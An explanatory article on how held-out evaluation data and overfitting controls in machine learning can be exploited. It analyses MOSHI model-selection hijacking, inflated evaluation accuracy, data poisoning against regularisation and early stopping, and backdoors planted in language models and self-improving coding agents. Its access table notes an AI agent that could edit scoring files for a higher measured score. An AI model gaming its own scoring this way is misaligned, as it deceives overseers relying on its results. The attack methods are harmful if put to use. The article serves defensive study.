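# Security of Machine-Learning Training and Validation: How Held-Out Data and Overfitting Controls Can Be Exploited

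## What do training, validation and test sets do, and who can interfere with them?

Outsiders, or the developers themselves, can distort how a machine-learning model is built or judged by tampering with the data or code involved. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Each example usually pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as the name of the thing in the picture. Developers divide their examples into three sets. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the test set for a final estimate of how well the chosen version will do on new cases.

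Validation and test scores determine which model a company deploys and which entrant wins a contest, so anyone who can influence the scores can affect the outcome. Research on such attacks belongs to adversarial machine learning, which *Moshi Moshi?* (Petrucci, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) dates to a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies the field's attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Moshi Moshi?* presents its attack as the first on model selection, the step at which developers use validation scores to choose among finished candidates.

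### One classifier from raw images to deployment

Suppose a hospital group wants software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. It has 70,000 images, each labeled by a radiologist. The developers use 50,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They split by patient, so that no patient's images appear in more than one set. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace what may be the first train–test split to Woody Bledsoe, who also split his data by person. Around 1960, he obtained 1,800 handwritten characters that researchers at Bell Labs had collected from 50 writers. He trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, getting about 60% of their characters wrong.

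The classifier is a neural network, a layered formula with perhaps millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training algorithm computes the network's output on a small batch of X-rays, measures the error with a loss function, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this through many passes over the training set, called epochs. The developers have to set other values, called hyperparameters, outside this loop. These include the size of the shifts (the learning rate), the number of layers, and the number of epochs.

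Training error is a poor guide to those choices because a large network can fit almost anything. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, in which the experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones. The network still reached zero training loss, but it got 90% of the test images wrong, the same as random guessing. It had overfitted, meaning that it had fitted peculiarities of one data set that do not recur in new data.

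Developers have several controls against overfitting. The most common form of regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared parameters, where λ is another hyperparameter. Training then favours small parameters unless large ones improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Data augmentation slightly alters each training image every time it is used, for instance by cropping it at random, so the network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, which keeps the output from depending on any single unit. All the units are switched on when the trained network is used. For early stopping, developers measure the loss on the validation set after every epoch. If it falls until epoch 30 and then fails to improve for ten more epochs, they stop training and restore the parameters from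 epoch 30.

How much these controls matter varies. Hardt and Recht report results for one network of 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images:

| Random crops | Squared-parameter penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100% | 89.05% |
| yes | no | 100% | 89.31% |
| no | yes | 100% | 86.03% |
| no | no | 100% | 85.75% |

Cropping raised accuracy on held-out images by about three percentage points, and the penalty added almost nothing. All four versions classified every training image correctly, so they could not be told apart by training accuracy. Many modern networks do not follow the curve in older textbooks, on which error on new data rises once a model becomes too complex. Hardt and Recht found that bigger models often predict better even after they fit the training data exactly. Theory therefore gives the hospital's developers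 little help in choosing a network, so they rely on held-out images.

They train, say, twenty versions with different hyperparameters, score each on the 10,000 validation images and keep the best. If they had only a few hundred X-rays, they could not set aside that many, and a small validation set would rank the versions unreliably. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) advises against the simple holdout for small data sets. The usual substitute is k-fold cross-validation. The developers divide the data into k equal parts, or folds. For each hyperparameter setting, they train k times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the model on it, and average the k scores. They then retrain on all the data with the best setting. Five folds and twenty settings require 100 training runs plus the final one, so projects with large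 networks and plentiful data tend to use one validation set instead.

Cross-validation usually works well, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call a rigorous understanding of it an open problem, and contrived cases can break it. Suppose the labels are coin flips, and a learning rule always predicts 1 if the training labels contain an odd number of 1s and always predicts 0 otherwise. The true error is 50%, but cross-validation that leaves out one example at a time estimates it as exactly 0% if the whole set has an even number of 1s and exactly 100% if it has an odd number.

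Once the developers have chosen a version, they run it on the test set once and report the result. If the result is good enough, the hospital deploys the classifier. In practice, the sets are not always used as their names suggest. Many published benchmarks come with only a training set and a test set, and researchers who try one model after another on that test set are using it as a validation set.

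### Why a held-out score is informative

The true error of a classifier is its average error over the whole population of cases it might meet, which nobody can measure. A held-out set gives a sample of that population. If the classifier was fixed before anyone drew the sample, each held-out image is like one toss of a biased coin, and the average over many tosses settles near the coin's real bias. Hoeffding's inequality makes "near" exact. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1,

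P( |held-out error − true error| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of being misled that one is willing to bear, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the held-out error then lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true error. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln 40 is about 3.69; dividing by 20,000 and taking the root gives 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the X-ray classifier gets 91% of the test images right, its true accuracy should lie between roughly 89.6% and 92.4%. With 1,000 images the margin would be 4.3 points, and halving a margin always takes four times the data. On CIFAR-10, whose test set also has 10,000 images, the margin easily covers the quarter of a point between the two networks trained with cropping.

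Nothing in the formula refers to the network. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, the bound does not depend on the learning algorithm or on the training set, whereas guarantees that start from training error grow looser as the class of possible models grows richer. They split the true error into a sum that shows where the held-out set comes in:

true error = (true error − validation error) + (validation error − training error) + training error.

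A large middle term indicates overfitting, and a large last term indicates underfitting, meaning that the model has not learned even its training set. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the first term, but only if the examples are independent, come from the population of interest, are correctly labeled, and had no influence on the model. Nearly every way of exploiting held-out data, and many of the ways people mislead themselves with it, violate one of these assumptions.

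It is easy to overlook that test examples are not independent. Bledsoe's ten test writers each supplied 36 characters, but these are not 360 independent examples, because a writer with poor handwriting is hard to read in every letter. The margin would be about 7 points if all 360 characters were independent, and it grows to 43 points if only the ten writers are counted as independent. The hospital has the same problem if its 10,000 test images come from 2,000 patients.

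The population of interest can differ from the one in the test set by accident or by design. Hardt and Recht recount that MNIST, a famous benchmark of handwritten digits, derives from data in which the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high-school students, so its makers had to shuffle the two together. An attacker can exploit such a difference by building a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. If no test input contains the trigger, the score is accurate for inputs without it but doesn't measure how the model behaves when it is present.

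Developers mostly take it on trust that labels are correct. Some 49,000 online workers in 167 countries labelled ImageNet, the image collection behind many advances of the 2010s, and no developer who downloads such a set checks every image. Someone who can rewrite part of a validation set may be able to decide which candidate wins without changing any of the candidates. The theorem also assumes that scores are calculated correctly, so a person or program with write access to the scoring code can change the result without altering the data.

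Of the assumptions behind a held-out score, ordinary work most quickly undermines the one that the held-out data had no influence on the model. Even picking the best of several candidates biases the winner's score. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech give the example of two models whose validation errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. If both models have the same true error, the lower measured error is an underestimate unless both measurements are too high, so the winner looks better than it is 75% of the time. The bias is modest if the candidates existed before anyone saw a validation score. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that r such candidates change the 2/δ in the error bound to 2r/δ, which for 100 candidates and 10,000 images widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.0. If the developers use each score to design the next candidate, that guarantee no longer holds, and a contestant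 who submits often enough can use the scores to extract the answers to a hidden test set.

Test items can also enter the training data directly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt observes that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although statisticians had prescribed locking them in a vault. Training data from large web crawls may therefore include test questions, and an outside evaluator cannot tell which ones.

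### Who has access, and what they could gain

A NIST presentation of its taxonomy lists an attacker's possible capabilities as control over the training set, model or source code, and query access. Who has each capability depends on how a project divides its work. The table gives typical cases, but real arrangements are often looser.

| Actor | Can read | Can change | Could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
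| Data contributor | Own examples; often the deployed model's outputs | Own images and labels, which may land in any of the sets | Errors or a backdoor in the finished model |
| Dataset host | Every file it stores, including published test labels | Any file, and the division into sets | Influence over every model built from its copy |
| Outsourced training service | The client's data, the code and the trained models | Data, hyperparameters, choice of model, reported scores | Larger bills, cheaper work than the client paid for, a backdoor |
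| Competition entrant | Training data, leaderboard scores, sometimes unlabelled test inputs | Only its own submissions | Prize money, rank, reputation |
| Developer | Usually everything, unless someone else holds the test labels | Splits, settings, number of attempts, which results to publish | Publication, sales, approval to deploy |
| AI agent that writes or runs the training code | Whatever its account and tools can open | Code and data, and the scoring files if permissions allow | A higher measured score, which its own training may have rewarded |

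A dataset host can affect many users at once. Platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle distribute data sets already divided into training, validation and test parts, and Petrucci and colleagues note that some have hundreds of thousands of downloads. They also describe why a training service might interfere. A provider that bills for computation could supply a validation set built to favour power-hungry models. The client would then choose an expensive model through its usual selection procedure, probably without a drop in accuracy to arouse suspicion. *Atlas* (2025), a proposal for tracking where models and data come from, describes a cruder attack in which the service poisons the training data while preparing it. A dataset host might also pass off one data set as another.

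Attackers with different kinds of access can work together. A data provider normally cannot change hyperparameters (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*), and neither can a client who only sends queries to the finished model. But a data provider can plant examples that make the model memorise more of its training set, and a client working with that provider can then determine more reliably whether a given person's record was in it. Anyone who assesses each row of the table separately will miss this combined attack.

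A lot of interference involves no attacker. Competitions and benchmarks reward good scores. The Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, paid $1 million, and Hardt remarks that technology executives now recite benchmark results to shareholders. An entrant may tune a model to the leaderboard without breaking any rules or intending to deceive anyone. Other people interfere by mistake.

Deliberate, negligent and accidental contamination of a test set can leave the same traces in the data. Say the X-ray classifier scores 88% in testing and 85% on new patients, and an auditor finds that 2,000 of the 10,000 test images were also in the training set. If the network gets all of those right and 85% of the rest, the duplicates account for the whole difference. A training service might have copied them in to make a cheap model look worth its price. A developer with a deadline might have added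 more data from the same archive and chosen not to check it closely. Or a script that matched patients by name might have missed duplicates because of misspellings. The auditor could tell these cases apart only from access logs, correspondence or a pattern across several projects.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) similarly divides the sources of harmful code on model-hosting platforms into malicious uploaders, contributors who do not know safe practice, and attackers who have hijacked a maintainer's account. Hijacked accounts are a problem for users who rely on reputation, because the altered files appear under the name of an author they have good reason to trust.

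## Can altered validation data decide which model is chosen?

In model-selection hijacking, an attacker alters only the validation set, leaving the training data, candidate models and scoring code unchanged. The attacker chooses the changes so that a candidate with a property they want, such as slowness, gets the lowest validation loss. The developers then deploy that model, which was trained normally but which they would otherwise have rejected.

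### How many altered examples reverse a ranking

Suppose the hospital group has narrowed its X-ray classifiers down to two. On clean validation images, model A has an average loss of 0.20 and model B has 0.25, so the developers would choose A. An attacker prefers B and has made altered images on which A's average loss is 1.0 and B's is 0.2. If these images replace a share p of the validation set, the average losses become

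A: 0.20(1 − p) + 1.0p = 0.20 + 0.80p

B: 0.25(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.25 − 0.05p

B wins once 0.85p exceeds 0.05, which happens when p is above about 5.9%. In a validation set of 10,000 images, altering 589 is enough.

More generally, if the attacker's preferred model trails another candidate by g on clean images and leads it by h on altered ones, it scores higher overall when the altered share exceeds g/(g + h). The attack therefore requires the smallest altered share when the best candidates perform similarly on clean images. With twenty candidates, the preferred model must beat all nineteen others, so the altered share must exceed the highest of the nineteen thresholds.

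The number of images the attacker needs also depends on how much loss a single image can cause. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which has no upper limit because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class. If A gives the labelled class a probability of one in 10,000, its loss on that image is 9.2. If the altered images all have this effect on A and B's loss stays at 0.2, the attacker would need to alter only 56 of the 10,000 images. Developers who rank models by accuracy instead of loss reduce the effect of each altered image, because a wrong answer then counts the same however confident the model was.

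### How MOSHI makes the altered examples

The arithmetic assumes that the attacker can find images that hurt A much more than B. The main evidence for this comes from MOSHI (MOdel Selection HIjacking), an attack developed at the University of Padua. In the thesis *Model Selection Hijacking Attack*, Petrucci (2024) tried to make developers choose models that use a lot of energy and reported success rates of up to 98.6%. Petrucci and colleagues added other objectives and a speech task in their 2025 preprint. Pajola, Petrucci and colleagues (2026) then published a shorter conference version, *Model Selection Hijacking Adversarial Attack*.

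MOSHI generates its examples with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The training loss has one term that penalizes inaccurate reconstructions and another, the KL divergence, that pushes the lists towards a standard bell-curve distribution. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers into new images. The version in MOSHI also takes a label as input, so each generated image has a label.

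The attack adds a third term, the hijack cost. Let m be the property the attacker wants more of, such as running time. Each candidate c gets a weight

α_c = (highest m − m_c) / (highest m − lowest m),

and the hijack cost H is the average over all candidates of α_c times the candidate's loss on newly generated images. If three candidates take 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds per image, their weights are 1, 0.67 and 0. Raising H therefore means producing images on which the fast candidates do badly. At each training step, the program rebuilds some real images, generates new ones from random numbers, runs every candidate on the new ones and adjusts the generator to reduce

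(rebuilding loss + KL divergence − H)².

The zero weight only removes the slowest model from the average. The formula does not reward a low loss for that model, so the generated images may hurt it as much as the other models, and then the attack can fail. The square may also be a weakness. The expression is zero whenever H equals the sum of the other two terms, even if all of them are large, so minimizing it does little to make the generated images realistic. That would fit Petrucci and colleagues' observations that the rebuilding loss and the hijack cost followed the same trend during training, and that the finished images looked almost nothing like the originals. Their own explanation is that the two terms work against each other.

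They tried the attack with several choices of m. For the generalisation objective, m is a candidate's loss on the original validation set, so the attack favours models that do badly on new data. For latency, m is the time a candidate takes to process a set of inputs. For energy, they used a simulator of specialised chips that save power by skipping operations on zeros. They also counted the units with non-zero outputs in each network, a rough measure of energy use that needs no simulator. The simulator could not handle their speech networks, so they used only the count for those.

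### What the attacker has to know

The victims in these experiments chose among networks trained on three standard data sets.

| Data set | Task | What differed among the candidates | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 1 to 10 layers, three layer widths, six learning rates | 180 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour pictures, 10 classes | 2 to 8 blocks of layers, three widths of the last hidden layer, two learning rates | 42 |
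| Speech Commands | One-second recordings, 35 spoken commands | 2, 4, 6 or 8 convolutional layers, two widths of the last hidden layer, two learning rates | 16 |

Petrucci and colleagues attacked each full grid and smaller groups within it, such as the ten MNIST networks that shared a learning rate and a layer width. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim's trained models. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows only which architectures and settings the victim will try, so they train substitutes and hope that images that work against the substitutes will also work against the real candidates.

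MOSHI's black-box attacker knows much more than an outsider who can only query a finished model, which is what "black-box" usually suggests. Under the preprint's threat model, the attacker can read the training set in both settings but not change it, although Pajola and colleagues write in their abstract that MOSHI works "without any access to training data". A dataset host can read the training set but would have to guess which candidates each user plans to compare. A training service may know the candidates, but if it also reports the scores, it could report false ones without altering the validation data.

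### How well the attack worked

The preprint's headline figures are a 75.42% success rate, an 88.30% fall in generalisation, an 83.33% rise in latency and a rise of up to 105.85% in energy consumption. The conference paper's results for the full grids, with the whole validation set replaced, are much less consistent. Each entry below is the hijacked choice's value divided by that of the model the victim would normally have chosen, so a value above 1 is a gain for the attacker.

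| Setting | Objective | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Generalisation (loss) | 21.27 | 1.12 | 4.14 |
| White-box | Latency | 3.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| White-box | Energy (simulated) | 1.24 | 1.01 | – |
| White-box | Active units | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63 |
| Black-box | Generalisation (loss) | 21.27 | 1.18 | 2.32 |
| Black-box | Latency | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Black-box | Energy (simulated) | 1.24 | 1.01 | – |
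| Black-box | Active units | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.81 |

The 83.33% rise in latency is the average of the six latency ratios, and all of it comes from MNIST. Without MNIST, the average ratio is 0.84, so the attack led the victim to choose models with 16% lower latency on average. The 105.85% figure for energy combines a 12.65% rise in simulated energy use with a 167.98% rise in active units, and MNIST again accounts for the increase in active units. On CIFAR-10, simulated energy use rose by about 1%.

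Some of this difference comes from the candidates. The attacker can only promote a model that the victim has already trained, so the selected model can't be slower than the slowest candidate. The models in the MNIST grid had from one to ten layers. Petrucci and colleagues also found that the attack did more damage when the candidates were more varied.

The success rate needs similar care. They score an attack as

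(m of the hijacked choice − m of the normal choice) / (highest m of any candidate − m of the normal choice),

and count any score above zero as a success. If the normal choice takes 10 milliseconds and the slowest candidate takes 40, an attack that leads to an 11-millisecond model scores only 0.03, but it counts as much as one that leads to the slowest. The 75.42% is also an average of 66 table entries, some of which stand for a single attack and others for eighteen. Counting each attack once gives success rates of 95% on MNIST, 67% on CIFAR-10 and 52% on Speech Commands.

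For the generalisation objective, Petrucci and colleagues measured success by loss on the original validation set. The model normally chosen is the one with the lowest loss on that set, so any change in the choice counted as a success. If an attacker had filled the validation set with noise and the victim had then chosen at random among the 180 MNIST networks, the attack would have succeeded 179 times out of 180. MOSHI succeeded in 81 of 82 attempts, which shows that it disrupts selection but not that it can steer the choice towards a particular model. Neither paper reports a comparison with random replacement.

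The remaining objectives are a better test of steering, because changing the winner at random could make the chosen model either faster or slower. On these objectives, the preprint's tables imply 140 successes in 150 attacks on MNIST, 31 in 54 on CIFAR-10 and 8 in 28 on Speech Commands. The evidence for steering is good on MNIST (which has simple images and a wide range of candidate models), weak on CIFAR-10 and almost absent on Speech Commands. Petrucci and colleagues suspect that their generator is poorly suited to sequences such as sound.

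White-box and black-box attackers did about equally well when they replaced the whole validation set. Petrucci and colleagues also tested replacing only 10%, 20%, 50% or 80% of it. White-box attacks were then stronger on the two image tasks, and replacing the whole set had no clear advantage over replacing part of it. This may be because, as in the calculation for models A and B, adding more altered images gains the attacker nothing once the ranking has been reversed. On Speech Commands the results were erratic, with average scores for active units far below zero. A few failures can outweigh many successes in these averages because the score cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. For example, if the normal choice takes 38 milliseconds, the slowest candidate takes 40 and the hijacked choice takes 10, the score is −14.

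Petrucci and colleagues conclude that MOSHI does not depend on the victim's validation method, but they tested only a single fixed validation set. Pajola and colleagues leave cross-validation to future work. Cross-validation would change the attack considerably. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) points out that poisoned examples in cross-validated data end up in both the training and validation parts of every split. The altered images would then change the candidate models as well as their scores, so the attacker could no longer calculate the ranking from fixed models. When developers tune regularisation on contaminated folds, the poisoned data likewise affects both the models and their scores.

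### What a clean final test would catch

If a generalisation attack makes the hospital choose a very bad classifier, the developers will see the problem when they run the model on an untouched test set. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so if the best MNIST network had a loss of 0.1, a network with 21 times that loss would be close to guessing. A classifier with 12% or 18% more loss than the best candidate, as on CIFAR-10, might well pass the test. Developers normally test only the chosen model, so they would not learn that a rejected one was better.

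Comparing the chosen model's validation and test losses may not reveal the alteration. With 6% of the validation images altered, model B has a validation loss of 0.247 and a test loss of about 0.25, which looks normal. Model A has a suspicious gap between its validation loss of 0.248 and its loss of 0.20 on clean images, but the developers have already discarded it. To find the problem, they would also have to score the leading runners-up on a second clean set.

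Accuracy tests don't measure running time or energy use, so developers have to measure these separately on the hardware they plan to use, then compare the results with a limit or with the other candidates. A fixed limit on running time would also prevent the attack if developers removed every candidate that exceeded it before looking at validation scores.

It is unclear how often MOSHI produced a model that was slow but otherwise good. Pajola and colleagues report a negligible effect on classification performance except under the generalisation objective. But Petrucci and colleagues write that the attacks on MNIST returned the same model for all the objectives. If they mean the same trained network, then the strongest latency result, a network 3.8 times slower, also had 21 times the loss, and an ordinary accuracy test would have exposed it.

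All of this assumes that the attacker cannot alter the test set as well, which a dataset host could do.

### Detection, and attacks that are harder to see

A person looking through the validation set would probably notice MOSHI's images because they are so unlike the originals. Petrucci and colleagues suggest that a detector such as MagNet, which looks for inputs unlike a model's normal data, could stop the current attack. They did not test one, and they expect better generators to produce more convincing images. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of MOSHI or a test of a defence against it.

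A detector that looks for unusual images would miss an attacker who uses only genuine ones. Suppose model A classifies 9,100 of the 10,000 validation images correctly and model B classifies 9,000 correctly, including 300 that A gets wrong. The attacker replaces 51 images that only A gets right with copies of 51 that only B gets right. B now leads by 9,051 to 9,049. Every image is still a real X-ray with a correct label, so only a search for duplicates or a comparison with a trusted copy of the set would reveal the swap. The attacker needs to know the two models' answers or be able to predict them from substitute models.

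Changes to the images themselves can also be too small to see. Tao, Feng and colleagues described an attack on evaluation data in *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2022), three years before the MOSHI preprint. They took images that a model misclassified and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to lower its loss on the correct label, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images classified 9.8% of clean images correctly and 100% of the adjusted ones. An untrained network went from 8.5% to 82.6%. The adjusted images had correct labels, so checking the labels would not have revealed the attack.

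The attack by Tao and colleagues is meant to get one bad model past a required standard, such as 99.9% accuracy, so it does not involve choosing among candidates. They also tested defences. The best known, adversarial training, uses training images altered to mislead the model. On CIFAR-10 this lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 84.1%, and the attacker could still raise the measured accuracy to 96.9%, hiding about four-fifths of the model's errors. A training method designed for this threat gave a better trade-off between clean accuracy and hidden errors but did not remove the risk. The attacker in these experiments could use the model's parameters to compute the adjustments. Tao and colleagues left for later work whether adjustments made for one bad model would also raise another's measured accuracy.

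Nobody seems to have used such small changes for MOSHI's aim of controlling which model is chosen. This may be difficult, because changes that mislead one network often mislead others too. A black-box attacker relies on this to transfer changes from substitute models to the real candidates, but it is an obstacle when the same image has to mislead model A but not model B.

### When evaluation results feed back into the system

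If a system uses evaluation results to modify itself, altered evaluation data can change the system as well as decide which candidate is chosen. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) studied coding agents, AI programs that write software. These agents test themselves on a benchmark, then use the scores and transcripts to rewrite their own instructions and supporting code, while the underlying language model stays the same. For each type of security flaw, such as fetching a web page without checking the site's security certificate, the researchers wrote five clean and five poisoned programming tasks. They counted the attack as successful if an agent that had improved itself on the poisoned tasks later wrote vulnerable code for an ordinary task. The altered benchmark here affects how the candidates are made, whereas MOSHI can only change the ranking of existing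 ones.

Evaluation data can also affect which training data developers adopt. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models. This requires poisoned data to reach training, so they left out cases in which the attacker's data are used only for evaluation. In one of their scenarios, the attacker supplies a poisoned training set and a separate test set with no backdoor examples. Both sets contain the same hidden cue to the answers, so a model trained on the first does well on the second. Scores rose by 14.8 to 46.8 percentage points over the baseline across three tasks and two model families. A developer who compared training sets on this benchmark would see a strong reason to use the poisoned one. Wu and colleagues did not study whether developers would adopt data because of such a gain, and they ran each configuration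 only once.

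## Can controls against overfitting be exploited?

Regularisation, early stopping, dropout and data augmentation limit how much a network can learn from the peculiarities of its training set. Poisoned examples are peculiarities too, so these controls can weaken an attack that developers don't know about. How much they help depends on the data developers use to tune them. An attacker who can reach the training software can also sabotage the controls, for example by tampering with the random choices behind dropout, augmentation and the order of the training examples. Developers rarely check that these choices are random.

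### A penalty tuned on clean or poisoned data

The influence of the validation data is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter, w, which predicts the same value for every case. The training set has 100 targets. Ninety of them equal 1, and an attacker has changed the other ten to 11. The learner minimises the squared errors plus a penalty,

Σ(yᵢ − w)² + λw²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

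w = Σyᵢ / (100 + λ) = 200 / (100 + λ).

Without a penalty, the estimate is 2, twice the correct value. The developers try different values of λ and keep the one with the lowest squared error on the validation set. This λ brings w closest to the mean of the validation targets. If the validation data are clean, their mean is 1, so the developers choose λ = 100 and the estimate is 1. If the attacker has also poisoned one validation target in ten, the mean is 2, so the developers choose λ = 0 and keep the wrong estimate. With one poisoned validation target in twenty, they would choose a λ of about 33 and get an estimate of 1.5.

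Always using λ = 100 would not solve the problem, because on 100 clean targets that penalty gives w = 100/200, half the correct value. A clean validation set cannot repair every attack either. The penalty only pulls w towards zero, which helps here because the poison pushed w up. If the attacker had instead changed the ten targets to −9, all the targets together would sum to zero, and w would be 0 whatever λ the developers chose.

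### When the attacker and the learner both adapt

In this example the poison stays the same while λ changes, but a capable attacker would anticipate the tuning. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, treated the contest as an optimisation problem with two levels. At the lower level, the training algorithm fits the parameters w to the clean data D and the poison P for a given λ:

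w*(λ, P) = the w that minimises [loss on D and P + penalty].

At the upper level, the learner and the attacker push the fitted model's loss on a trusted validation set in opposite directions:

min over λ, max over P: validation loss of w*(λ, P).

To improve the poison, the attacker's program must calculate how the validation loss would change if it altered one pixel of one poisoned image, even though that pixel affects the loss only through training. The program trains the model for a set number of steps, then goes back through them, using the chain rule to add up the pixel's influence on the loss. The same calculation gives the influence of λ. The program moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and λ in the direction that lowers it, retrains the model, and repeats. The poisoned images start as copies of training images with the wrong labels, and those labels stay fixed. The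 procedure may miss the most harmful poison, so the worst possible damage may be greater than the damage it finds. On the other hand, the formula puts the learner at a slight disadvantage because it lets the attacker respond to λ, whereas real developers tune λ after the poison has arrived.

Earlier tests of poisoning kept λ fixed, which can overstate or understate the damage. In the one-parameter example, the best λ for clean data is 0. A tester who keeps that value after poisoning will report that ten poisoned targets double the estimate, although a learner who retuned λ on trusted data would suffer no harm. If the tester instead fixes λ at 100, the test will show no harm, but developers who tune λ on contaminated data would deploy an estimate of 2. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that a 2015 study by Xiao and colleagues overstated the damage, and they call its results "overly pessimistic"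 about regularisation.

Their 2021 experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on three image tasks with two classes each. The longer follow-up, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, added small neural networks. Each of its training sets had 5,000 images, and the attacker replaced up to 1,750 of them. Its trusted validation sets had 500 or 1,000 images. For logistic regression, the four ways of setting the penalty compared as follows.

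| Penalty | Test error without an attack | Test error as poison increases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Rises sharply |
| Tuned on clean data, then fixed | Low | Rises sharply |
| Large and fixed | Higher, especially on CIFAR-10 | Rises moderately |
| Tuned on the trusted set during the attack | Low | Rises moderately |

As the share of poisoned data grew, the tuned penalty became stronger and then levelled off, so it could compensate for only a limited amount of poison. Penalising the absolute size of the parameters instead of their squares helped about as much. Regularisation made more difference to the neural networks than to logistic regression, probably because an attacker can manipulate a more flexible model in more ways. When each layer had its own penalty, the penalties for the later layers rose faster at first, which suggests that the poison did more damage there.

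A larger trusted validation set did not always help, because the attacker in these experiments could read the set and used it to design the poison. When the set was small, the poison overfitted it and did less damage on new test images. With no penalty, test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was therefore higher when the validation set was larger. With a tuned penalty, larger validation sets gave higher test error on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but lower error on CIFAR-10. An attacker who could not read the trusted set would presumably gain nothing from its size, so developers have a reason to keep it secret as well as clean.

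All of this concerns poison meant to raise the overall error, where the learner strengthens the penalty because the validation loss goes up. If the poison leaves that loss unchanged, as a well-made backdoor does, tuning won't strengthen the penalty in response. The researchers left such targeted attacks to future work.

### Early stopping as an accidental defence

Developers who stop training early can also avoid the effects of some poisons without knowing they are there. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of network on 25 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, for 100 epochs each, in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*. These poisons alter the whole training set, mostly through changes too small to notice, and leave the labels correct. Some researchers have proposed that people use them to make their photographs useless to anyone who collects the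 images without permission.

Error-maximising poisons alter each image so that an already trained network misclassifies it. Error-minimising poisons make the loss on each image so low that the network has little left to learn from it. Other poisons add the same faint pattern to every image of a class, so the network learns the pattern instead of the object.

| Poison | Best test accuracy in 100 epochs | Test accuracy at the end |
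|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 10 optimisation steps | 83.4% | 61.8% |
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 57.3% | 8.2% |
| Error-minimising, separate change for each image | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Error-minimising, one change per class | 33.2% | 19.2% |
| Four coloured patches, one pattern per class | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The 250-step poison was among the strongest known if the victim trained to the end. At epoch 8, however, the network still classified 57.3% of test images correctly, seven times the final figure, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe the poison as seven times less effective. This overstates the benefit of early stopping. If clean data would have given about 90% accuracy, stopping at epoch 8 reduced the drop caused by the poison from 82 percentage points to 33, a factor of 2.5, and a classifier that is wrong on 43% of images is still of little use.

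Early stopping also did little against poisons that the network learned quickly. Across the 25 poisons, the sooner the training loss fell, the lower the network's best accuracy tended to be. The patch pattern, which was made without optimisation, limited the network to 24.5% accuracy at its best epoch, although the patches were slightly visible.

In these experiments, the best epoch is the one with the highest accuracy on clean test images, and a victim with a clean validation set would find roughly the same one. A victim who downloads a fully poisoned collection and splits it into training and validation sets might not, because both sets would carry the same class patterns and a network that relied on those patterns would score well in validation. Early stopping would then favour the later, more damaged versions of the network, just as poisoned validation data led to the choice of λ = 0.

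When poison affects only inputs that contain a particular phrase, even accuracy on clean validation data does not show that training should stop before the attack succeeds. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) describes attacks that made a language model misjudge the sentiment of texts containing the title of a James Bond film. The attacks succeeded even though training stopped when validation accuracy peaked. Their success rate rose gradually during training, so stopping earlier gave moderate protection but reduced accuracy somewhat.

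*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) measures this trade-off for a model with three billion parameters. The poison was 92.8% effective after ten epochs and 21.4% effective after two, but validation accuracy was 4.5% lower at two epochs. Training for all ten epochs with a learning rate ten times smaller reduced effectiveness to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%. The validation score was still improving at epoch 2, so a developer who stopped there would sacrifice accuracy to guard against an attack that may not exist.

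### Choosing which neurons to drop

The attacks described so far leave the control working as designed. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) instead studied an attacker who replaces the dropout code. The attacker could be a cloud company that trains the model for a client, one of its employees, or someone who has secretly added a modified library to the client's software.

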